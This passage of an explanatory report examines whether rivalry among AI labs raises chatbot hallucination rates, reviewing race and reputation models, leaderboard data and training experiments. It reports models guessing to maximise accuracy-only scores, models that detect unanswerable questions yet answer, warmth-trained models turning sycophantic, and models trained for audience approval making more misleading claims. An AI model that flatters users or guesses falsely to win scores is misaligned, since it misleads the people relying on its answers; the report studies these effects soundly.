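The labs also compete again at every release. Suppose each lab waits in every round until the other rushes, then rushes in every round after that. At $s = 1/3$, a lab that rushes first earns 60 in that round and 40 in every later round, compared with 50 in every round if both keep waiting. Waiting pays if the lab values the next round's income at least half as much as this round's. But this works only if each lab can tell whether its rival rushed, and a lab can see its rival's release date and test scores but not how much testing the rival skipped.

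### Races with a finishing line

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The danger they modelled is a catastrophe, but they suggest the model also applies to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - \sigma$ wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $\sigma$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

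Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $\sigma e$ more to it than letting another team win. But the team would have won with probability $1/n$ anyway, and in those cases it has now added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

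$$\sigma = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this is above 1. At this level no team gains by changing its choice alone, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium. More teams and more enmity lead to less safety. A larger $\mu$ leads to more, because skill then decides the race and skimping on precautions gains a team little.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more makes the race more dangerous. For $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

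| What teams know | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 33% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% |

When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level is only as high as its lead over the second team divided by $e$, so a close race is dangerous. More teams generally mean more risk. But if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team seldom beats many others.

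These results depend on one team taking the prize and on safety lowering a team's score. Neither condition holds in the three labs' market. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept selling their models after November's launches, and a lower hallucination rate raises a model's place in the Artificial Analysis index. The finding about information fits better, since each lab can see its rivals' results in public rankings within days and the leading models are only a few points apart. But where accuracy adds to the score, a close race gives a lab a reason to make its models more accurate.

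In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) let teams earn money during the race as well as at the end. A race has $W$ rounds, each paying $b$, and the first team to finish wins a much larger prize $B$. Safe teams pay a cost in each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe teams avoid the cost and move at a higher speed $v$, but with probability $p$ they suffer a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. They may also be caught in any round and lose that round's income. The researchers simulated a population in which teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

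In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. Two safe teams each get half of it. Two unsafe teams also share it and get there $v$ times as fast, but each keeps its half only with probability $1 - p$. Both teams are therefore better off safe when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{v}$$

That does not mean that safe behaviour will spread. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe team and half against an unsafe one. Over one meeting of each kind, the unsafe team collects three halves to the safe team's one, before allowing for speed and setbacks. Safety wins out only if $1 > 3v(1 - p)$, or

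$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}$$

If unsafe teams are 50% faster, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, all teams end up unsafe although all would earn more if all were safe, as in the two-lab example. This range grows with more teams, because at least one of them is more likely to be unsafe and win.

In a long race, regular income matters more than the final prize, and the chance of being caught matters more than speed. At a setback risk of 60%, unsafe teams took over the short race in the simulations, while safe and conditionally safe teams took over the long one. Han and colleagues also found conditions in which teams were too careful and welfare would rise if they took more risks. They define welfare as the average payoff of the teams, which excludes harm to users who receive false answers, so this result does not justify releasing inaccurate models.

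The three labs earn a regular income from their models, so their competition looks more like the long race. A lab whose leaders expect a decisive prize soon might still behave as if it were in the short one. In either case, the setback is a poor match for factual errors, because a lab does not lose everything it has earned over a wrong birthday or an invented book title. For errors like these $p$ is close to zero, and in a short race the model then predicts that teams will rush and benefit from it. People may not behave like the simulated teams, however. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this with human players.

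### Quality that buyers discover after use

Race models mostly leave out customers who stop buying. Economists have studied such customers for decades in markets for experience goods, whose quality buyers discover only after use. Chatbot answers are experience goods, at least when the user eventually finds out whether they were right.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep a promise of high quality that no court enforces. They assumed that buyers share information freely, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all future sales of high-quality goods. Even so, they showed that firms will always cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, because a firm that makes no profit on future sales loses nothing when its customers leave. High quality lasts only if the price is far enough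 above cost for the lost future profits to outweigh the one-time gain from cheating.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large this margin must be. Let $c(q)$ be the cost of making a good of quality $q$, $c(q_0)$ the cost at the lowest quality on the market, and $r$ the interest rate from one purchase to the next. A firm that keeps up its quality earns $p - c(q)$ in every period, worth $\frac{1+r}{r}(p - c(q))$ today. A firm that cuts quality and then leaves the market earns $p - c(q_0)$ once. Keeping quality up is at least as profitable when

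$$p \ge c(q) + r\,[c(q) - c(q_0)]$$

Competition from new firms keeps the price from rising above this level. Suppose that a good answer costs 10 to produce, a careless one costs 6 and $r$ is 5%. The required margin is 5% of the difference in cost, or 0.20. If customers detect poor quality only some of the time, Shapiro's analysis divides $r$ by the probability of detection. When that probability is one in ten, the required margin rises to 2.00, a fifth of the cost of the good answer.

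Both effects operate in the market for AI models. Customers buy often, so $r$ is low, but users miss many false answers, which raises the margin needed to keep sellers honest. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) showed that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay. Sellers who choose their quality once and for all set it below the level they would offer fully informed buyers.

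Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, considered buyers who cannot judge quality well even after use, as is true of many people who ask chatbots about unfamiliar subjects. Reputation still has some effect in this setting, because high-quality firms lose fewer customers to dissatisfaction and gain others by word of mouth. Higher fixed costs can also lead to higher quality, which is relevant to labs that spend heavily on training before they sell anything.

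Competition affects reputation in two opposite ways. One is that it can lower prices and so remove the profit margin that makes a good reputation worth keeping. Klein and Leffler largely avoided this problem because their assumptions rule out competition for market share, as Kranton (2003) pointed out in *Competition and the incentive to produce high quality*. If a firm can win customers by promising the same quality at a lower price, the margin may shrink.

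Competition also lets disappointed customers switch to another firm. In a model by Hörner (2002), buyers see results that only roughly reflect a firm's effort, and the threat that they will leave for a competitor makes good firms work hard. In *Product Quality, Reputation and Turnover* (Rob and Sekiguchi, 2001), buyers discipline two competing firms by switching whenever quality turns out too low. The firm with the better reputation charges more and sells more until a bad result sends its customers to the other.

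For the three labs, the evidence on prices is ambiguous. The autumn's price cuts look like a sign that competition is reducing margins, but the cost of running models may have fallen as much as prices did. The leading models differ widely in their hallucination rates, so customers could switch to a more accurate one. It is unclear whether errors lead them to do so, since users may not notice a false answer or may assume that every chatbot makes such mistakes.

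### Firms between the lab and the user

Many people use a lab's model through another company's product, such as a legal research tool or a travel agency's chatbot. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, modelled a market of such intermediaries, which they call AI agents. Each agent buys answers from a model, checks them and sells them to users. It chooses which model to use, what price to charge and how much effort to put into checking. Users can see the model and the price but not the effort, which lowers the hallucination rate from $h_0$ to

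$$h = h_0\, e^{-\beta x}$$

where $x$ is the effort and $\beta$ measures how well checking works. A user who receives a hallucination notices it and leaves for good.

If agents expect no repeat business, they do no checking and compete only on price and choice of model. If they do expect it, they check as long as the effort costs no more than the future profit it protects. The price must therefore include a margin, for the same reason as in Klein and Leffler's model. Checking increases with the share of users for whom errors are costly, so the model predicts more careful and more expensive services in law and medicine than in entertainment.

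Iyidogan and Ozkes give a numerical example with two models. One costs 0.05 per answer and hallucinates 20% of the time, and the other costs 0.30 and hallucinates 13% of the time. Agents use the cheaper model and check its answers until high-stakes users make up about 26% of the market, then switch to the more accurate one. In a market like this, high-stakes users give a lab a reason to reduce errors even if the lab never deals with them directly.

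In the example, effort stops rising at about 1.97. The paper puts the hallucination rate at that point below 2%, but its formula gives about 5% for the cheaper model. The formulas also suggest that effort stops there because any more checking would drive away casual users. These users value a correct answer at 1 and lose 1.5 from a false one, so at the price of 0.87 they already get almost nothing out of the service.

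The result depends heavily on users noticing every hallucination. If they noticed only one in ten, the same calculation would require a price of about 2.40 to keep agents checking as hard. That is slightly more than the service would be worth even to the high-stakes users in the example, who value a correct answer at 3 and lose 10 from a false one. The assumption is more realistic for a law firm that checks every citation than for someone who asks a chatbot about history. The labs do not compete in this model, because their prices and hallucination rates are fixed.

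*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that chooses how much to invest in reducing errors. It covers ordinary failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, but not catastrophes. The lab supplies several competing firms, which bear the cost of any errors, and both the lab and the firms can pay for further training to make errors rarer.

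Competition generally makes firms invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer errors has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, but taking those customers doesn't raise the industry's profit. Under Tsoy's formulas, the reward for cutting costs is a third larger for the firm than for the industry when two firms sell fairly similar products (a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). But competition also shrinks profits, so each firm's safety target falls as more firms enter.

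The lab in this model has an $s$ of zero, in the terms of the two-lab example, but still has a reason to reduce errors because its clients will pay more for a safer model. It may invest too little because bargaining leaves it with only part of the value it creates. It invests more when it charges clients by subscription than by the token. The model includes only one lab, so it does not directly describe rivalry between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

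### Competing for scores and capability

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, do model competition between labs. Each lab $i$ divides its investment among several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics, and tries to maximize

$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) - \text{cost}_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of labs, $\theta_{ik}$ is lab $i$'s level in capability $k$, and $\sigma$ is now a curve that turns the difference between two labs into the probability that one beats the other in a comparison. Whoever runs the evaluation sets the weights $w_k$.

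A small improvement in capability $k$ is worth $w_k$, the weight the evaluation gives that capability, times the slope of the curve relating a lab's chance of winning a comparison to its lead in quality. On the usual S-shaped curve, the slope is 0.25 when two labs are level and about 0.10 when one wins 88% of comparisons, so an improvement is worth more than twice as much in a close contest. But if factual accuracy has a weight of zero, improving it is worth nothing however close the contest is, unless it also improves a capability that has weight. In this model, rivalry strengthens whatever incentives the evaluation already contains, so it could reduce errors as easily as increase them.

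The researchers compared the economic model with results from LM Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, for March 2024 to September 2026. Labs improved more where they were further behind. For every 10 points a lab trailed its best rival in a category, its next releases gained 4.8 points more, and the relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading and tenth-ranked AI models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leading and fiftieth-ranked models shrank by 66%. Labs kept some of their particular strengths and weaknesses throughout.

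This pattern is what one would expect if labs respond to their rivals, but a lab's weakest category may also simply be the easiest to improve, whether or not it has competitors. Raman and colleagues found that catching up had more to do with a lab's own weakness in a category than with an unusually strong rival there, and they do not claim that the rankings caused the pattern. Their analysis covers eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. None measures factual accuracy, so the data cannot be used to tell whether labs neglected it.

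The study also has evidence on how much a lab loses by falling behind. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers can use many labs' models, models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled 70% of the text in the data. A lab that falls well behind therefore seems likely to lose business. But the same data count against the winner-takes-all assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model. From January 2025 to August 2026, the effective number of labs sharing the traffic, a measure that gives more weight to larger shares, rose by a factor of 2.7. OpenRouter carries only part of AI use, and its customers may find switching unusually easy.

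Competition may weaken the incentive to build more capable models. In *Power Couple?*, Gui and Dai (2026) study AI's energy use. In an extension of their economic model, two developers first choose how capable to make their AI models and then set prices. Because the developers share the market, each has less to gain from added capability than a monopolist would. Revenue may also grow more slowly with capability when both are improving their models. The developers therefore give more weight to the cost of electricity and may not build the most capable model they could.

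This effect weakens when the market is large enough. In the paper's American case, both developers build the most capable model once the market's potential passes $170.5 billion. Gui and Dai consider this plausible, since investment in AI in the United States reached about $286 billion in 2025. But their estimate of how fast a model's value grows with its capability is very uncertain, because it is based on three yearly observations and uses investment as a proxy for what customers would pay.

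The economic model does not include factual error. A developer that builds a less capable AI model saves electricity, but the theory gives it no reason to spend the savings on accuracy. The extension shows that competition need not push labs towards capability, but their market appears to be large enough for them to pursue capability anyway.

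## Experiments on training and competition

Whether rivalry leads a lab to tolerate errors depends partly on how much removing them lowers the model's other scores. A lab in a close contest has a reason to tolerate errors if reducing them would take several points off its result on a prominent test, but not if all its other scores would stay the same. Researchers have measured this trade-off in experiments. They have also tested whether models become less truthful when training rewards them for winning people's approval.

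### A consistency check on four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues proved that guessing maximizes accuracy, and they also tested how scoring affects the appeal of a simple technique for reducing errors. In February 2026 they gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then compared its two answers. If it judged them consistent, it gave the first one. Otherwise it abstained. The technique relies on guesses varying more than known answers do, so it doesn't catch a false answer that a model gives every time.

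At first the questions did not mention any scoring rule. The paper gives each model's accuracy and its score with one point off for every wrong answer, and the other shares follow by subtraction:

| Model | Right, without → with check | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
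| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

With the check, Gemini 3 Pro gave about two fewer wrong answers for each right answer it lost, and GPT-5 gave about four fewer. A developer who compares versions by accuracy would still reject the check for all four models, but one who deducted more than about half a point for each wrong answer would adopt it for all of them.

The researchers then added an open rubric to each question, stating how much credit an abstention would earn. The check now raised every model's score, whether or not there was a penalty for errors:

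| Model | No penalty, without → with check | One-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

In the condition without a penalty, the rubric told the models never to abstain, so the researchers changed the technique and had each model pick the better of its two answers when they disagreed. The small gains in that condition therefore come from having a second try, not from abstaining.

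With the one-point penalty, the check was worthwhile even when the models did not know about the penalty. For example, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. So the penalty is the main reason to use the check. Telling the models about the penalty also helped, even without the check. Grok 4 scored 0.02 with neither the check nor the rubric, 0.21 with only the check and 0.22 with only the rubric. The rubric, a sentence in the prompt, helped Grok 4 about as much as the check and needed only one answer per question, while the check needs two answers and a comparison.

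However, the models did not adapt well to larger penalties. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by abstaining from every question.

A smaller comparison in the same paper shows that a gain of a few points in accuracy can come with many more false answers. With no rubric, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained from the rest. Told to give its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, which is almost ten extra wrong answers for each extra right one.

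These results show which version of a model scores best under each scoring rule, but not that any lab rejected a technique like this because of its effect on accuracy.

### Training on hard problems

During post-training, labs can also change how readily a model abstains. They use reinforcement learning to make models better at mathematics and programming. A program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether this training makes models less likely to say that they cannot answer.

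The researchers trained four open models on about 40,000 competition problems. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than a lab's flagship. As on most benchmarks, a right answer earned one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned nothing. Training with this scoring made the models decline less often, as one would expect. On a set of word problems that had no answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, declined 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after training.

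The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the model must work out which one from the average of the others. The problem has no single answer if the list's starting number is left out. A model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37 after ordinary training, but answered that it did not know after training that included unanswerable problems.

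The following figures are simple averages over three sets of unanswerable questions and five mathematics tests:

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, ordinary → mixed training | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 83% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6% → 91% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5% → 13% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

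Three of the models learned to decline most unanswerable questions and lost between two and four points of accuracy. The smallest model barely learned to decline until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. Qwen2.5-7B lost about ten points of accuracy when such problems made up half of its training data.

One of the three unanswerable sets consisted of factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues take success on this set as evidence that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge in general. But the study included no answerable factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of the factual set, and a model that had started to say "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics would have done just as well. The study shows that this kind of training can suppress abstention and that a small change can restore it,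 but not how many ordinary factual errors the change would prevent.

Shi and colleagues link their result to OpenAI's own tests, in which models trained to reason at length hallucinated more than other models. But training a model to reason need not make it hallucinate more. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a later OpenAI model that also reasons before it answers, abstained from about half of the SimpleQA questions in OpenAI's published results.

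### Rewarding "I don't know"

If training that pays nothing for abstaining teaches models to guess, the obvious remedy is to pay something. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave models one point for a right answer, took one away for a wrong answer and varied the reward $r$ for abstaining. A model with a probability $p$ of being right expects $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points from answering, so it should answer only when

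$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

They tried this with Qwen-3-4B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" to the usual four options. The untrained model, without the extra option, got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. Training gave these results:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
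| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The model followed the incentive closely. At a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, it should answer whenever it is more than 25% sure. It never abstained at that reward, since even a random pick from four options is right 25% of the time. Raising the reward to 0.3 removed 29 wrong answers and about 13 right ones per hundred questions.

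The trade is much worse when compared with the untrained model, as wrong answers fell by 22 points and right answers by 19.5. Some of the loss in right answers didn't come from abstaining, because the model trained at −0.5 answered every question and still got seven points fewer right than before training. But the test had only about 100 questions, so differences of several points may be chance.

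With the reward of 0.3 for abstaining, IBM's smaller Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct abstained from every question. It initially answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, well below the 65% break-even point. A model below that point that can't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones gets the highest reward by never answering. Rewarding abstention therefore works only as well as the model can judge its own answers.

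On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite hardly ever tried saying "I don't know", so it had no chance to learn that this was rewarded. Its right answers still rose from 50% to 66%, and its wrong ones fell from 50% to 34%. Jha and colleagues then trained another version that had first studied examples in which "I don't know" replaced 30% of the correct answers. This version got 35% right and 26% wrong, so its share of wrong answers was 8 percentage points lower, but its share of right answers was 31 points lower. Where practice can teach a model to solve the problem, making it more capable is a much better way to reduce errors, because it doesn't sacrifice right answers. This doesn't work for facts the model has never seen, such as a person's birthday, because practice can't supply them.

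There is evidence that models often detect that a question has no answer but answer it anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters just before they began to reply. It compared the scores the models gave to the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an abstention. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference between these scores correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time on average. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

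The researchers traced the choice between answering and abstaining to typically about 5% of each model's components. Early in the computation, some of these components push the model towards answering. Others later push it towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the earlier push. A small separate program that read the activity of these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by themselves, and it cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. Part of the problem can therefore be solved without teaching the model anything new or making it refuse more questions that it could answer.

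A similar approach outperformed reinforcement learning in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained the model in four ways to answer only above a stated level of confidence and found no consistent gain from the changes they tested. They also trained a separate selector to estimate whether each of the original model's answers was correct, and showed an answer only if the estimate was high enough. For comparison, they asked the original model to judge its own answers and adjusted its stated confidence to match its past results.

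On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector raised the share of questions the system answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. Out of every hundred questions, the system gave about 26 right answers instead of 16, while the number of wrong ones stayed between four and five. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector beat the model's own judgement but scored worse than a system that never answered. The failure of reinforcement learning is weak evidence in itself, because the researchers had a single small computer and each run used only 504 questions, far fewer than a lab could use.

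### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how competing directly for approval affects models' truthfulness. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two versions of each text. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 different people who chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

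GPT-4o then checked the texts against the product descriptions, biographies and articles. These are the results of the second method for the kinds of text that misstate facts:

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Texts with false or misleading claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
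| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article said at least 78. Both models had been instructed to stay truthful.

The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter while it won more contests. Some of the paper's other headline comparisons combine results from different experiments. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two results came from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%,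 with a standard deviation of 9.5 points across repeated checks.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by age, sex, education and income instead of by a short biography. The models' win rates rose by about as much as before, or more. But disinformation on social media rose by 9% on average instead of 71%, misleading sales claims rose by 18% instead of 29%, and disinformation in elections did not rise on average. Models can evidently learn to please an audience without telling it more falsehoods, but whether they do depends on the audience.

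The study also cannot separate the effects of competition from those of extra training, because it compares the trained models with untrained ones and not with models trained on randomly chosen texts. In a check with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, but they said only which description would make them more likely to buy. The training included no equivalent of a customer returning a product that doesn't match its description or leaving a bad review. It resembles a market in which buyers never discover poor quality, where, according to economic theory, sellers have the least reason to be honest.

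### Friendlier models

Even without competition, a lab may make a model less accurate by giving it a manner that people enjoy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer. Four were open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the fifth was OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o. The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them with more empathy and informality but keep the facts the same. They trained each model on the rewritten replies and tested it before and after.

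The warmer models gave more wrong answers on every test. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, or about 60% of the original rate.

The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when it expressed admiration for the model. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', often because they agreed with the user. Researchers call this habit sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that showed it.

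This study includes a control that *Moloch's Bargain* lacks, in which the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so training on these conversations does not in itself make a model less accurate. Warm replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference. Merely instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

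Four of the five models did as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a lab that relied on such tests would have seen no reason to withhold the warmer version. The study provides less evidence about abstention, because the researchers excluded replies in which a model declined to answer, except on conspiracy theories, where they counted declining as correct. They also tested only one fairly simple kind of training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest trying to reward warmth and accuracy together, which might avoid the trade-off.

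### People in a race

Unlike these studies of what training does to models, Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* examined people's decisions. It paired 338 participants online as rival companies. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, or the two split it if they tied. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

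Under these rules, two players who always play safe would each earn 59 units on average over nine rounds. Two who always play unsafe would each earn about 61 when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. Players in the two riskier groups therefore had a strong shared interest in safety, but they often chose unsafe development.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people who disliked risk would choose unsafe development less often, but neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns and found that players reacted to their opponents. When a player had just played safe and was level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round were 80% to 90% higher if the opponent had made an unsafe move.

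The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction, with those ahead more likely to make another unsafe move. Domingos and Han found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

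The experiment had no group that developed the technology without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. The setback also fell entirely on the player who took the risk, whereas users bear much of the harm when an AI model gives a false answer. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), replaced the players with frontier language models and found that the models followed more extreme strategies than people did.

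### From the experiments to a lab

Most of the training studies used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and some signs suggest that larger models lose less by learning to abstain. When the reward for abstaining was 0 or 0.3, Qwen kept far more of its accuracy than the smaller Granite, but it lost more at the negative rewards. In each model family that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the larger model was generally better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. But the work they review found that neither size nor longer reasoning reliably makes a model abstain when it should. The four frontier models in the SimpleQA experiment were also overconfident, although their makers have since replaced them.

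Labs have the means to adopt both remedies. Mixing unanswerable problems into training requires no new method, and a consistency check requires no training. A lab would lose a few points of accuracy, and the check would also require producing two answers and comparing them. Two to four points can decide which model comes first on a test that counts only right answers. If this leads a lab to keep a model that guesses, competition has contributed to the errors.

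The same trade of accuracy for fewer hallucinations could raise a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. If the check affected GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience as it did on SimpleQA, the model's accuracy would fall by seven points and its hallucination rate would fall from 86% to 24%. The first change would lower its index score by 0.7 points and the second would raise it by 3.1, for a net gain of 2.4 points, as long as the model did not also abstain on the tests that give no credit for abstaining.

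The approval experiments are harder to apply to a lab. Simulated customers cannot cancel a subscription, and a programmer will notice code that fails to run sooner than a reader will notice a wrong date. The warmth study applies best to labs because it included a commercial model and a control, and labs train their models to be friendly. It shows that a popular product feature can raise the error rate while standard scores stay the same, but not that rivals' products caused any lab to add the feature.

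None of these experiments varied the number of competitors, or how close the competition was, and then measured factual errors. A lab could run part of that test by training two copies of a model and offering both to customers. It would choose among versions of one copy by accuracy and among versions of the other by a score that penalizes errors. Until a lab publishes such a comparison, evidence about the effect of rivalry has to come from the models that competing labs have released.

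## Measured error rates of successive models, 2025 to 2026

Between August 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each more than halved the share of hard factual questions that their leading models answered wrongly. Over the same period, Google's hallucination rate fell from about 85% to 11% and OpenAI's from 81% to 59%, while Anthropic's rose from about 49% to 57%. Anthropic's rate could rise while its errors fell because its newer models miss far fewer questions.

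### OpenAI's reasoning models on PersonQA

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before they answer. Their system card gave results on PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about public figures, and compared them with the earlier o1:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 16 / 53 = 30% |
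| o3 | 59% | 33% | 33 / 41 = 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 48 / 64 = 75% |

On PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test, o3 gave 12 more right answers per hundred questions than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. The company published these numbers with the models, so it knew at release that o3 made about twice as many errors on this test as o1. Because the test is internal to OpenAI, it can't show whether rivals were also releasing models that made more errors than their predecessors.

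### AA-Omniscience scores by release

AA-Omniscience covers all three labs. In the table below, "≈" marks a figure calculated from the model's other published scores. All the error rates are calculated this way, and rounding can shift them by about a point. The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how long a model reasons before it answers.

| Lab | Model | Released | Test version and date of score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error rate |
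|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (high) | Aug 2025 | v1, Nov 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026 | v1, Apr 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
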